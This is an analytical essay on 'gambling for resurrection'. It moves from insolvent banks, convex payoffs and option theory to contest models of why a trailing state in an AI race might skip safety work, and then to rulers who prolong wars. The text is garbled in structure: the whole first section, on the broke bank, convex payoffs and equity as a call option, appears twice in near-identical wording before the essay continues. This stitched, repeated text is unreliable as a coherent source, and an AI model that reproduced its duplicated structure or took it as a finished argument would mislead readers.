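# Winner-take-all beliefs and the incentive to gamble in an AI race between states

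## What gambling for resurrection is and why it needs a convex payoff

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bet that loses on average because it offers the only chance of escaping an otherwise likely defeat. Economists use the idea to explain how failing banks behave, and political scientists have applied it to rulers who are losing wars. A state that trails in a race to build advanced AI may face the same temptation, for instance to skip safety work because careful work would only guarantee second place. Whether it does depends on how much it would gain or lose from each outcome, and a bank is the easiest case in which to see why.

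### A bank that is already broke

Suppose a bank owes its creditors 100 and holds assets worth 90. If it closes today, the creditors get 90 and the shareholders get nothing. It could instead take a bet that turns its assets into either 130 or 30, with equal chance. The bet lowers the expected value of the assets from 90 to 80, but the shareholders should still want it. If the bank wins, the creditors take their 100 and the shareholders keep 30. If it loses, the shareholders get nothing, as they would have without the bet. Their expected payoff therefore rises from 0 to 15.

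Limited liability makes this possible because the owners can lose only what they have invested, and others bear the rest of the losses. An owner who is liable for everything would refuse the bet. That owner is 10 in the red today and would end up either 30 ahead or 70 in the red, which averages out to 20 in the red.

| | No bet | Bet wins | Bet loses | Average with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
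| Shareholders with limited liability | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Their creditors | 90 | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Shareholders and creditors together | 90 | 130 | 30 | 80 |
| An owner liable for everything | −10 | 30 | −70 | −20 |

Some liability rules fall in between. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* describes banks whose shareholders had double or triple liability. If the bank failed, they owed more than their original stake, but their liability was still capped. In the example, an owner who must cover shortfalls of up to 50 is indifferent, because the result is minus 10 without the bet and an average of minus 10 with it. With any lower limit, the owner gambles. So an owner who gambles may still have something left to lose, as long as the losses stop counting some way short of the worst outcome.

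Actual gambles of this kind tend to look duller than a coin toss. Bruche and Llobet (2010), in *Walking Wounded or Living Dead?*, describe insolvent banks that roll over bad loans, which hides the losses and buys time in which the borrowers might recover. (How common such behaviour is remains in dispute; Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, found distressed banks reducing their risk.)

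### Convex, linear and concave payoffs

A payoff here is a rule that assigns each outcome a value to the decision-maker. It is convex if it curves upward, so that a gain in position adds more value than an equal loss removes. It is linear if the gain adds as much value as the loss removes, and concave if the loss removes more than the gain adds.

The bank example has all three payoff shapes. If assets start at 80 and then rise or fall by 50, the shareholders gain 30 from the rise and lose nothing from the fall, so their payoff is convex. The creditors can never collect more than 100, so they gain only 20 from the rise but lose 50 from the fall, which makes their payoff concave. The two payoffs always add up to the bank's total assets, so the combined payoff is linear.

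The general statement is Jensen's inequality, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. For a convex payoff $f$ and an uncertain outcome $X$,

$$E[f(X)] \ge f(E[X])$$

where $E$ stands for the average over everything that might happen. In words: the average of the payoffs is at least as high as the payoff from the average outcome. With a concave payoff the sign turns round, and with a linear one the two sides are equal.

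Only a convex payoff rewards variance, the spread of outcomes around their average. Suppose a bank can choose among three bets with even odds, each leaving it with 80 on average. The first pays 110 or 50, the second 130 or 30, and the third 160 or 0. As the spread widens, the shareholders' average rises from 5 to 15 to 30, while the creditors' average falls from 75 to 65 to 50. Their combined average stays at 80, so an owner with a linear payoff has no reason to prefer any of the three bets.

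Jensen's inequality compares a bet with a certain outcome of the same average, but a bad bet has a lower average than staying put. The gain from convexity therefore has to exceed the loss from the lower average. For the broke bank's shareholders that loss is zero, since assets of 90 and assets of 80 are both worthless to them. If the bank instead had assets of 150 and was offered the same gamble, a gain of 40 or a loss of 60, the shareholders would have 50 without the bet and either 90 or nothing with it, an average of 45. Convexity would still give them 5 more than they would get from certain assets of 140, but the bad odds would cost them 10, so they would decline.

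A bad bet can be worth taking only if the payoff is convex, and even then it may not be. If the payoff is linear, nothing offsets the bad odds. If it is concave, variance makes the bet even less attractive, and the decision-maker turns down even fair bets. Governments probably have concave payoffs in ordinary circumstances. Few would stake half their territory on a coin toss to win an equal amount of someone else's.

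### Equity as a call option

The shareholders of an indebted company hold a call option, which is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price on or before a certain date. The holder uses the option if the asset turns out to be worth more than the price and otherwise lets it lapse. Black and Scholes (1973) explained this in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* with the example of a company that has a single issue of bonds due in ten years and pays no dividends until then. In effect, the bondholders own the company's assets and have given the shareholders an option to buy them back by paying off the debt. When the bonds fall due, the shares are worth the assets minus the debt, or zero, whichever is greater, just as they are for the bank's shareholders.

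In 1974, the economist Robert Merton published a model of corporate debt based on the same insight. In an interview with Mitchell (2004), in *Model Mind*, he explained that a graph of what shareholders receive against the value of the firm's assets is identical to the payoff of a call option on the whole firm. He also credited Black and Scholes with the application to debt. Merton had shown by then that an option gains value as the variance of the underlying asset rises, which is Jensen's inequality applied to a market price.

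Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, worked out what these results about the value of shares imply for how owners behave. They observed that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur has invested $10,000. Such an owner has a strong incentive to pick projects with a huge payoff and a tiny chance of success, since the owner captures most of the gains and the lenders bear most of the losses. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own liability is limited to a small stake.

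In Jensen and Meckling's formal version, an owner chooses between two projects that cost the same and have the same total value, but one is safer. The owner promises the safe project, sells bonds at a price that reflects the promise, and then switches to the risky one. The firm's total value doesn't change, but the shares rise in value and the bonds fall. Jensen and Meckling then made the risky project worth less than the safe one and found that the owner may still prefer it, as long as the value shifted away from the bondholders exceeds the value destroyed. The broke bank's bet meets that condition because it shifts 25 away from the creditors and destroys 10, leaving the shareholders with a gain of 15.

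The analogy needs two qualifications. Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to anticipate the switch and pay less for the bonds from the start, so the owner would bear the cost of the temptation. Lenders can also write restrictions into the contract, but to rule out every risky choice, these would have to cover most of how the firm operates.

The other qualification is that a bank's upside is limited, because its assets are mostly loans, which never pay back more than the borrower owes. My example, like most textbook ones, lets the assets rise without limit.

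## What gambling for resurrection is and why it needs a convex payoff

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bet that loses on average because it offers the only chance of escaping a likely defeat. Economists use the idea to explain how failing banks behave, and political scientists have applied it to rulers who are losing wars. A state that trails in a race to build advanced AI may face the same temptation, for instance to skip safety work because careful work would guarantee second place. Whether it does depends on the shape of its gains and losses, which is easiest to see in a bank.

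### A bank that is already broke

Suppose a bank owes its creditors 100 and holds assets worth 90. If it closes today, the creditors get 90 and the shareholders get nothing. Now someone offers the bank a bet that will turn its assets into either 130 or 30, with equal chance. The average is 80, so the bet loses 10 on average, but the shareholders should still want it. If the bank wins, the creditors take their 100 and the shareholders keep 30. If it loses, the shareholders get nothing, as they would have anyway. Their average payoff rises from 0 to 15.

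Limited liability makes this possible because owners can lose only what they have invested, and others bear the rest of the losses. An owner liable for all losses would refuse the bet. That owner is 10 in the red today and would end up either 30 ahead or 70 in the red, which averages out at minus 20, worse than staying at minus 10.

| | No bet | Bet wins | Bet loses | Average with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
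| Shareholders with limited liability | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Their creditors | 90 | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Shareholders and creditors together | 90 | 130 | 30 | 80 |
| An owner liable for everything | −10 | 30 | −70 | −20 |

The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* describes intermediate rules, double and triple liability, under which shareholders owe more than their original stake if the bank fails, but only up to a limit. In the example, an owner who must cover shortfalls up to 50 loses 10 without the bet and an average of 10 with it, and so is indifferent. With any lower limit, the owner gambles. The gambler may therefore still have something to lose, since it is enough that the losses are capped short of the worst outcome.

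Actual gambles of this kind tend to look duller than a coin toss. Bruche and Llobet (2010), in *Walking Wounded or Living Dead?*, describe insolvent banks that roll over bad loans in order to hide their losses. (How common such gambling is remains in dispute; Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, found distressed banks reducing their risk.)

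### Convex, linear and concave payoffs

A payoff here is a rule that assigns each outcome a value for the decision-maker. It is convex, or curves upward, if a gain in position adds more value than an equal loss removes. It is linear if the gain adds as much as the loss removes, and concave if the gain adds less.

The bank example includes convex, concave and linear payoffs. Suppose the bank has assets of 80 and owes its creditors 100. If the assets rise by 50, the shareholders gain 30 and the creditors gain only 20, because they can't collect more than 100. If the assets fall by 50, the shareholders lose nothing and the creditors lose 50. The shareholders' payoff is therefore convex and the creditors' is concave. Their combined payoff is linear because it always equals the value of the assets.

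The general statement is Jensen's inequality, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. For a convex payoff $f$ and an uncertain outcome $X$,

$$E[f(X)] \ge f(E[X])$$

where $E$ stands for the average over everything that might happen. In words: the average of the payoffs is at least as high as the payoff from the average outcome. With a concave payoff the sign turns round, and with a linear one the two sides are equal.

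This is why only a convex payoff rewards variance, the spread of outcomes around their average. Take three bets that all leave the bank with 80 on average, paying 110 or 50, 130 or 30, and 160 or 0. As the spread widens, the shareholders' average rises from 5 to 15 to 30, while the creditors' average falls from 75 to 65 to 50. Their combined average stays at 80, so an owner with a linear payoff has no reason to care which bet the bank picks.

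Jensen's inequality, though, compares a bet with a certain outcome of the same average, and a bad bet has a lower average than staying put. Shareholders therefore gain from a bad bet only if convexity adds more to their payoff than the lower average takes away. The lower average takes nothing from the broke bank's shareholders, since assets of 90 and assets of 80 are both worthless to them. Now suppose the bank has assets of 150 and is offered the same gamble, a gain of 40 or a loss of 60. The shareholders have 50 if they decline and an average of 45 if they accept, since they end up with either 90 or nothing. Convexity gives them 5 more than they would get from certain assets of 140, but the bad odds cost them 10, so they decline.

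A bet that loses on average is worth taking only if the payoff is convex, and even then the convexity may not make up for the expected loss. If the payoff is linear, nothing offsets that loss. If it is concave, variance makes the bet even worse, and the decision-maker turns down even fair bets. Governments probably have concave payoffs in ordinary circumstances, since few would stake half their territory on a coin toss to win an equal amount of someone else's.

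### Equity as a call option

Shares in an indebted company work like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price on or before a certain date. The holder uses the option if the asset turns out to be worth more than the price and otherwise lets it lapse. *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973) illustrates this with a company that has a single issue of bonds due in ten years and pays no dividends until then. In effect, the bondholders own the company's assets and have given the shareholders an option to buy them back by paying off the debt. When the bonds fall due, the shares are worth the assets minus the debt, or zero, whichever is greater. The bank's shareholders have the same payoff.

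In 1974, the economist Robert Merton published a model of corporate debt based on this insight. In an interview with Mitchell (2004), in *Model Mind*, Merton explained that if you plot what the shareholders receive against the value of the firm's assets, the line looks identical to the payoff of a call option on the whole firm. He also credited Black and Scholes with the application to debt. Merton had already shown that an option's market price rises with the variance of the underlying asset, which is the same effect of convexity.

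Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, worked out what these results about the value of shares imply for how owners behave. They observed that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur has invested $10,000. Such an owner has a strong incentive to pick projects with a huge payoff and a tiny chance of success, and to leave the lenders with most of the losses. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when the player's own liability is limited to a small stake.

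In Jensen and Meckling's formal version, an owner chooses between two projects with the same cost and the same total value, one safer than the other. The owner promises the safe project, sells bonds at a price that reflects the promise, and then switches to the risky one. The firm's total value stays the same, but the shares gain value at the bondholders' expense. Jensen and Meckling then show that the owner may prefer the risky project even when it is worth less than the safe one, as long as it takes more value from the bondholders than it destroys. The broke bank's bet meets that condition because it takes 25 from the creditors and destroys 10 of it, which leaves 15 for the shareholders.

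Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to anticipate the switch and pay less for the bonds from the start, which would leave the owner bearing the cost of the temptation. Lenders can also write restrictions into the contract, but these would have to cover most of how the firm operates to rule out every risky choice.

The option analogy also overstates the upside of a real bank. A bank's assets are largely loans, and a loan never pays back more than the borrower owes. Heller, Peleg Lazar and Raviv (2019), in *Banks Risk Taking and Creditors Bargaining Power*, modelled a bank whose shareholders' payoff therefore has a ceiling as well as a floor. When the shareholders choose the level of risk, they raise it only if the borrower is in distress, with assets below the geometric mean of the borrower's debt and the bank's own debt, discounted for time. If the borrower owes 121 and the bank owes 100,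 this threshold is about 110 before discounting. Above it, the shareholders would lose more from extra variance than they would gain.

### The AI race, where nobody plays the creditor

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. In a race between states to build either, the state ahead is the leader and the state behind is the laggard. Most writers have the United States and China in mind.

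This race differs from ordinary technological competition in the prize that some people expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called that prize a decisive strategic advantage in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz, writing at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, traces the case for racing to this idea. If the first state with sufficiently powerful AI will decide the future of civilization, then a state that cares about its values has to build it before its rivals do.

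The definition is very hard to meet. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what meets the definition depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that dominating the world may take much more than threatening to destroy it. The incentive to gamble, however, depends on what a ruler (a head of government) expects. The winner-take-all belief is that the first state to build AGI or superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and that the others lose nearly everything at stake.

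Mateusz describes two bad bets available to a lagging state whose ruler holds this belief. The state can cut corners on safety to go faster, which raises the chance that it loses control of its own AI, with consequences up to human extinction. It can also attack its rival before the rival finishes.

The bank's shareholders profit from a bad bet because someone else bears the loss, but a state that loses control of a dangerous AI can't pass the loss on, since its own people suffer the catastrophe. Other countries may suffer too, and a callous government may ignore their suffering, but that doesn't reduce the damage at home. The state therefore looks like the owner with full liability, who turned the bet down. If a lagging state is to gamble because it expects to gain, something other than limited liability has to make its payoff convex.

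One candidate is a large jump in value at victory. Suppose the owner who is liable for everything also gets to keep a licence, but only if the bank ends up solvent. Without the bet, the owner has minus 10 and no licence. With it, the owner has an average of minus 20 plus half the value of the licence. If the licence is worth more than 20, the owner gambles despite paying every loss in full. In the race, the licence would be whatever comes with finishing first. A payoff with such a jump is not convex everywhere, since an owner safely above the solvency line has good reason to avoid risking the licence. Below the line, it works much as a convex payoff does, because a gain that crosses the line adds far more than an equal loss removes.

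The other possible source of convexity is a floor under losses, a point below which worse outcomes no longer make the decision-maker worse off. Limited liability creates such a floor by law. A ruler could also face one if they think defeat would be almost as bad as a disaster shared with the rival, or if they expect to lose power, and perhaps their life, in either case.

The jump and the floor have a rough parallel in finance. Dybvig and Hou, in *Gambling for Redemption or Ripoff, and the Impact of Superpriority*, distinguish owners who want to save a firm from owners who gain when bankruptcy becomes more likely. The first group gambles just enough to stay in business, because failure would cost them the firm's future. The second gambles heavily and fails most of the time, at the bondholders' expense. If the parallel holds for states, a jump in value would tempt a laggard to take enough risk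 to reach the threshold but no more, while a floor would give it no such reason to limit its risk.

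## How a prize for finishing first rewards a trailing competitor for taking risks

In a race where only the winner gets anything, a tiny lead at the finish earns the whole prize, and losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. These rules make the payoff convex for whoever is behind, even if every competitor bears all its own costs.

### A laggard two units behind

Suppose two states are racing to build AGI, and whichever has the more capable AI on a certain date takes the whole prize. The laggard is 2 units behind on some measure of capability. For simplicity, assume that the leader's progress is certain and that the laggard, if it sticks to safe research, advances at the same pace on average. The laggard's results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, so about two thirds of them fall within 1 unit of the average. It has about a 2.3% chance of beating its average by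 more than 2 units, which it must do to win.

The laggard could switch to risky research, which has a standard deviation of 3 but lowers expected progress by 0.5. It would then expect to finish 2.5 units behind, but that gap is less than one standard deviation, so its chance of winning would rise to about 20%. The table shows the chance of winning for a state that makes this choice from three starting positions, against a rival whose progress is certain.

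| Starting position | Chance of winning with safe research | Chance of winning with risky research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units behind | 2.3% | 20.2% |
| Level | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| 2 units ahead | 97.7% | 69.1% |

All of these come from one formula. If a state expects to finish with a lead of $m$ (negative if it is behind) and the standard deviation is $s$, then

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

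where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out below $x$. A larger $s$ pulls the fraction towards zero and the chance of winning towards 50%, which helps only a state whose chance was below 50% to begin with.

The laggard would choose risky research even if it lowered expected progress by up to 4 units, eight times the reduction in the example. It would accept this because losing by more doesn't reduce its payoff. Risky research gives it a 20% chance of finishing more than 5 units behind, which would almost never happen with safe research, but its payoff would be the same as if it finished 2 units behind. With a linear payoff, the laggard would choose safe research, because risky research would lower its expected progress by half a unit.

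The leader's chance of winning falls by the same 18 percentage points that the laggard gains, so the leader is harmed much like the creditors in the bank example. But the broke bank's bet destroyed some of the assets, whereas here someone always wins the whole prize.

### The S-shaped curve

A state's chance of winning, plotted against its position, follows an S-shaped curve that is convex for the state behind and concave for the state ahead. With safe research, the chance is 0.1% for a state 3 units behind, 2.3% at 2 behind, 16% at 1 behind and 50% when level, and the upper half of the curve mirrors the lower. A state 2 units behind therefore gains nearly 14 percentage points if it moves one unit forward and loses only about 2 if it slips one unit back. A state 2 units ahead gains only about 2 points from moving one unit forward and loses nearly 14 from slipping one unit back.

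If no luck remained in the race, the chance of winning would be zero for anyone behind and 100% for anyone ahead, so the graph would be a step. Luck smooths the step into an S. The convexity still comes from the step, so the incentive to gamble doesn't depend on the exact shape of the bell curve.

Economists and mathematicians have studied such contests for decades. McNamara (1988), in *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices*, analysed a continuous-time version in which two players control how strongly a score fluctuates but not its average drift. One player wants the score to end above zero and the other wants it below. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* covers contests with one or more rounds, in which a contestant does best to maximize variability in a weak position and minimize it in a strong one, though an intermediate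 amount is sometimes best for a contestant in between. In the two-stage patent race in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower is likewise more prone to choose the riskier of two paths that take the same effort on average.

With more than two competitors, even those who start level may want to gamble. According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, a contestant should prefer more risk, whatever the others do, whenever fewer than half of the contestants can win. Ten equal competitors for one prize each have a 10% chance, so each needs an unusually good result, much as a trailing competitor does. Two equal competitors each have a 50% chance and gain nothing from more risk. All the states in a race among many could therefore be tempted to gamble, whereas in a race between only two, just the one behind is.

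The inequality of the prizes also affects how much risk competitors take. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) lets identical players choose any distribution of results, at a cost, and shows that for a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes make output riskier but also higher on average. A winner-take-all prize may therefore draw out more effort along with more gambling, though the extra effort isn't guaranteed. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021), players decide only how long to keep gambling, and they gamble longest when the winner takes everything. If the odds are against them, more equal rewards lead them to stop earlier and perform better.

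### Races without a finishing line

The laggard in the example gambles because the whole prize is awarded on one date. A real race between states may have no such date, and the leader may gain a little more each year instead of everything at once. The trailing state can still have an incentive to gamble in that case.

*R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) models a race with infinitely many periods, in which each player chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance way of moving forward. The paper gives sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the low-variance option and the laggard the high-variance one. Cabral presents this as a formal version of the intuition from sports that the laggard has nothing to lose.

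Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied a related race in continuous time. The state variable is one player's lead over the other. The two players' choices jointly determine the variance of this lead but don't affect its average movement. They showed that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies neither player would gain by abandoning, in which each player's choice depends only on the current lead. In that equilibrium, patient players play it safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

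In the working-paper version of *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson (2004) specify that players receive a payoff at every moment, and that this payoff is a continuous, monotonic and bounded function of the gap between them. Because the function is continuous, a tiny change in position never produces a sudden change in payoff, so the payoff doesn't jump at victory. Monotonic means that moving ahead never makes a player worse off, and bounded means that the payoff has a ceiling and a floor.

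A trailing state can benefit from a risky bet because its share of the gains cannot fall below zero. Suppose two states share gains of 100 a year. They get 50 each when level, and each unit of lead moves 5 from the laggard to the leader. A state 10 units ahead therefore takes everything, and a laggard 10 units behind gets nothing. If that laggard takes a bet that moves it 4 units forward or 6 units back with equal chance, it ends up with either 20 or nothing, an average of 10, even though the bet sets it back 1 unit on average. A laggard only 4 units behind already gets 30 a year. The same bet would give it 50 or nothing, an average of 25, so it has no immediate reason to accept.

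There may still be a longer-term reason, because a player's present position also affects where it is likely to be later. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows how this works in a race that moves in steps. Let $s$ be a player's lead and $p(s)$ its payoff in the current period, which lies between 0 and 1. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1. Let $v(s)$ be the value of the position, an average of present and future payoffs in which each period counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, with $\delta$ below 1. If the gap widens or narrows by one step with the same probability $\phi$, and otherwise stays put, then

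$$v(s) = (1-\delta)\,p(s) + \delta\left[\phi\, v(s-1) + \phi\, v(s+1) + (1-2\phi)\, v(s)\right]$$

which rearranges to

$$v(s) - \frac{v(s-1)+v(s+1)}{2} = \frac{1-\delta}{2\phi\delta}\,\bigl(p(s)-v(s)\bigr)$$

The left side compares the value of a position with the average value of the positions one step either side of it. If a laggard is so far behind that its current payoff is zero, its payoff can only get better. Its position is still worth something because it may catch up one day, so $p(s)$ is below $v(s)$ and the right side is negative. The average value of the neighbouring positions is therefore higher than the value of the current one, which makes the value convex at that point. The signs are reversed for a leader who already gets the maximum payoff. Things "can only get worse" for the leader, as Cabral puts it, so $p(s)$ is above $v(s)$ and the value is concave.

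The same equation helps explain why patience matters. A player who barely cares about the future values a position at roughly its current payoff, so the value curve bends only where the current payoff bends. For a very patient player, Cabral shows that the value of every position approaches one half, because today's gap hardly matters in the long run. A trailing player whose current payoff is below one half then has a convex value, even when the gap is small. In these models the reward for a gamble is a better position later, so a player who didn't care about the future wouldn't give up anything now to take one.

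Assuming that a state's payoff has a floor is in one sense a weak assumption, since no state can lose more than everything it has. But the incentive to gamble depends on how close that floor is to the laggard's present position. If falling further behind would cost a state its export markets, then its allies and finally its territory, it still has a great deal to lose, and its payoff may well be concave over the whole range it cares about. Under the winner-take-all belief, every state that fails to finish first is at the floor, however close it came. Most real payoffs probably combine some prize for coming first with gains that grow gradually, which would weaken the incentive to gamble without necessarily removing it.

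### When the leader takes risks too

If two players divide a fixed total, extra variance in the gap between them can't help both, because whatever one gains the other loses. Anderson and Cabral also allow the total to vary, and give a condition under which both players choose risk while neither is too far ahead, and a dominant player then emerges quickly. For both to benefit from variance alone, the total must be larger when they are far apart than when they are close. Firms are often in this position, since a monopolist tends to earn more than two close rivals combined. Two evenly matched states might be too, if a close race forces both into heavy military spending that would end once one of them had clearly won.

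Leaders may also take risks that pay off on average. In Anderson and Cabral's model, the choice of risk does not affect average progress, but Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) allows the risky option to be faster or slower on average than the safe one, which produces steady progress. Liu's contest is winner-take-all. Success arrives at a random moment, and whoever is ahead at that point gets the whole prize.

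A laggard that stays in the race takes the risky option, however poor the average return. If it played it safe, the leader could do the same, the gap would never change, and the laggard would be spending resources on a race it could not win. This is more extreme than the two-units example, in which the laggard turns down risky research that would set it back by more than 4 units. The results differ because safe research in that example still involves some luck, so the laggard has a small chance of winning without the gamble.

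The leader in Liu's model is more selective about taking risks. It never takes the risky option if that option is no faster on average than the safe one, and always takes it if it's much faster. If the risky option is only somewhat faster, the leader plays it safe while the laggard is close behind and takes the risk once the laggard is about to give up. At that point, a little more progress could drive the laggard out, and the lead is large enough to survive a setback. So a state that takes risks in a race isn't necessarily behind or desperate.

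### Choosing a different path

A laggard can also increase its chances by taking a different research approach from the leader. In the example only the laggard's progress was uncertain, but suppose now that both states' progress has a standard deviation of 1. If the laggard copies the leader's approach so closely that the two always succeed or fail together, the gap stays at 2 units and the laggard is certain to lose. If it pursues an approach whose success is unrelated to the leader's, the standard deviation of the gap rises to about 1.4 and its chance of winning to about 8%. Even if the different approach is worse by half a unit on average, the laggard has about a 4% chance of winning.

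In the model in Cabral's 2000 paper, each player has a fixed research budget and chooses in every period between two paths, for instance two materials that might make a better superconductor. Players who choose the same path either both advance one step or both fail, while players who choose different paths get independent results. The leader wants to match the laggard's choice, because then the gap can't shrink, and the laggard wants to avoid a match. When the two paths are equally promising, each player picks each path at random half the time, because the other could exploit a predictable choice.

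When one path is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. The laggard knowingly accepts a lower chance of success in return for results that don't rise and fall with the leader's. This choice is rational and improves its chance of an upset, but on average it leaves the laggard further behind.

Cabral compares this with a sailing race between two boats, in which the leader does best to cover the other boat by staying on the same course, so that the wind favours neither. Tactics become much more complicated with more than two boats, and Cabral expects the same of research races with more than two players. The result does not hold if one path is far better than the other, because both players then take it. It also requires the players to choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Cabral suspects that a laggard who could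 see the leader's choice first would be better able to keep the gap from growing. In an AI race, publications and espionage might reveal that choice.

This model would be a good fit for a trailing state that bets on an unproven design for its AI systems, but it may not fit one that skips safety tests, because skipping tests is often a way to pursue the same approach faster.

### Research that fails and AI that causes harm

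A state in an AI race can take two kinds of risk. It can bet on research that may come to nothing, wasting its money and falling further behind if the bet fails. Or it can build or deploy a system that may cause a disaster, which may also hurt its rival and everyone else. The models above include only the first kind. When a gamble fails in these models, the gambler's position gets worse and the leader's gets better, and there is no outcome in which both lose.

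Adding such an outcome can reverse the laggard's decision, because the contest limits how much it can lose through defeat but not how much it can lose in a disaster. In the earlier example of a laggard 2 units behind, if risky research also brings a 10% chance of a disaster that ends the race, the laggard's chance of winning falls from 20% to 18%. It should still gamble if the disaster is no worse for it than defeat. But if the disaster is worse than defeat by twice the value of winning, the expected loss from disaster is 20% of that value. This exceeds the expected gain of 18%, so the laggard should stick to safe research.

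One decision can create both kinds of risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom once it arrives.

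*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that deliberately leaves out the shared danger. Participants played online in pairs as rival companies, choosing between Safe and Unsafe development over at least five rounds. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more in each round. Each Unsafe choice raised only that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The player who had progressed furthest at the end won a prize.

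Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which fits the theory only loosely. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern in exploratory analysis, after the data didn't support the hypotheses they had set out to test. The effect of race position after a round in which both players had chosen Safe was significant in only one of their two fullest statistical models. Unsafe was also less risky for a player who was behind, because a setback could only strike someone who won or tied. A player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payments without any risk. The experiment is therefore evidence about gambles that put only the player at risk, and weak evidence about whether people would endanger everyone else to catch up.

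Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that sharing the danger removes its deterrent effect. Earlier models of investment races assume that a player whose project fails loses only its investment. In Tan's model, a failed deployment of AGI is a catastrophe for both players, whichever of them deployed it. The loss from the catastrophe appears in the payoffs from both deploying and waiting, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and its size doesn't affect the decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though the expected result is negative, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

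The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a player who waits faces the same chance of catastrophe as a player who deploys. That may be roughly right if the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, but it's wrong if the leader is careful and the laggard's haste would create most of the danger. The laggard can then avoid much of the risk by waiting, so the harm from a catastrophe is again a reason not to gamble.

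## Why rulers may gamble even though their states bear the full loss

A state that loses a war bears the whole loss, but the ruler who chose to keep fighting may bear only a small part of it. Most of the loss falls on soldiers, taxpayers and later governments. The ruler loses office, and in some countries freedom or life, but beyond that point a bigger defeat makes little difference to the ruler. In the standard international relations account of gambling for resurrection, the limited loss is therefore in the ruler's payoff, not the state's.

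The distinction matters because war is hard to explain if each state is a single actor that bears all its own costs. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A then expects 50 from a war and B expects 30, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a settlement always exists if neither side is fond of risk. Most formal models of war have kept that assumption, as Gottfried and Trager (2016) observe in *A Preference for War*. If one side has a convex payoff, which makes it fond of risk, there may be no settlement that both prefer to fighting.

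(Even then, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds as the war and save the cost of fighting. Gottfried and Trager credit this point to the political scientist Robert Powell, who added that it wouldn't work in practice, because nobody could hold the loser to the result.)

### Citizens who judge by results

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) treats the ruler as an agent who is supposed to act for the citizens but knows much more than they do about a foreign conflict. Some rulers are too eager to fight and others too timid, and citizens want to deter both. Since they can't tell whether a decision was wise when the ruler made it, they have to judge by how the conflict turned out.

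Even when everybody means well, citizens following this rule may remove a competent ruler who made the best possible decision in a difficult case but had bad luck. The rule can also prolong a war that is going badly. The ruler may know that the war is not worth continuing, and fully informed citizens would end it, but the ruler fights on because ending it now would produce the bad result for which citizens remove rulers.

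Suppose the state would lose 20 by settling now. Fighting on has a 25% chance of recovering everything and a 75% chance of raising the loss to 60. Citizens remove any ruler whose war ends in a loss, whatever its size.

| | Settle now | Fight on and recover | Fight on and lose | Average if the war goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state's loss | 20 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| The ruler's chance of staying in office | 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% |

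A ruler who cares only about office fights on, although this costs the state another 25 on average. Most rulers presumably care about their country too. Let $q$ be the chance of recovery, $V$ the value to the ruler of staying in office, $w$ the weight the ruler puts on each unit of national loss, and $\Delta L$ the extra loss that the state should expect if the war goes on. The ruler gambles if

$$qV > w\,\Delta L$$

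In the example, $V$ has to exceed $100w$, which means the ruler would have to be willing to inflict a sure loss of 100 on the country to stay in office, five times the loss from settling. Only a rather selfish ruler, or one with good reason to fear what happens after leaving office, would do that. The value of $V$ is modest for a ruler who can expect a comfortable retirement and much larger for one who would go to prison.

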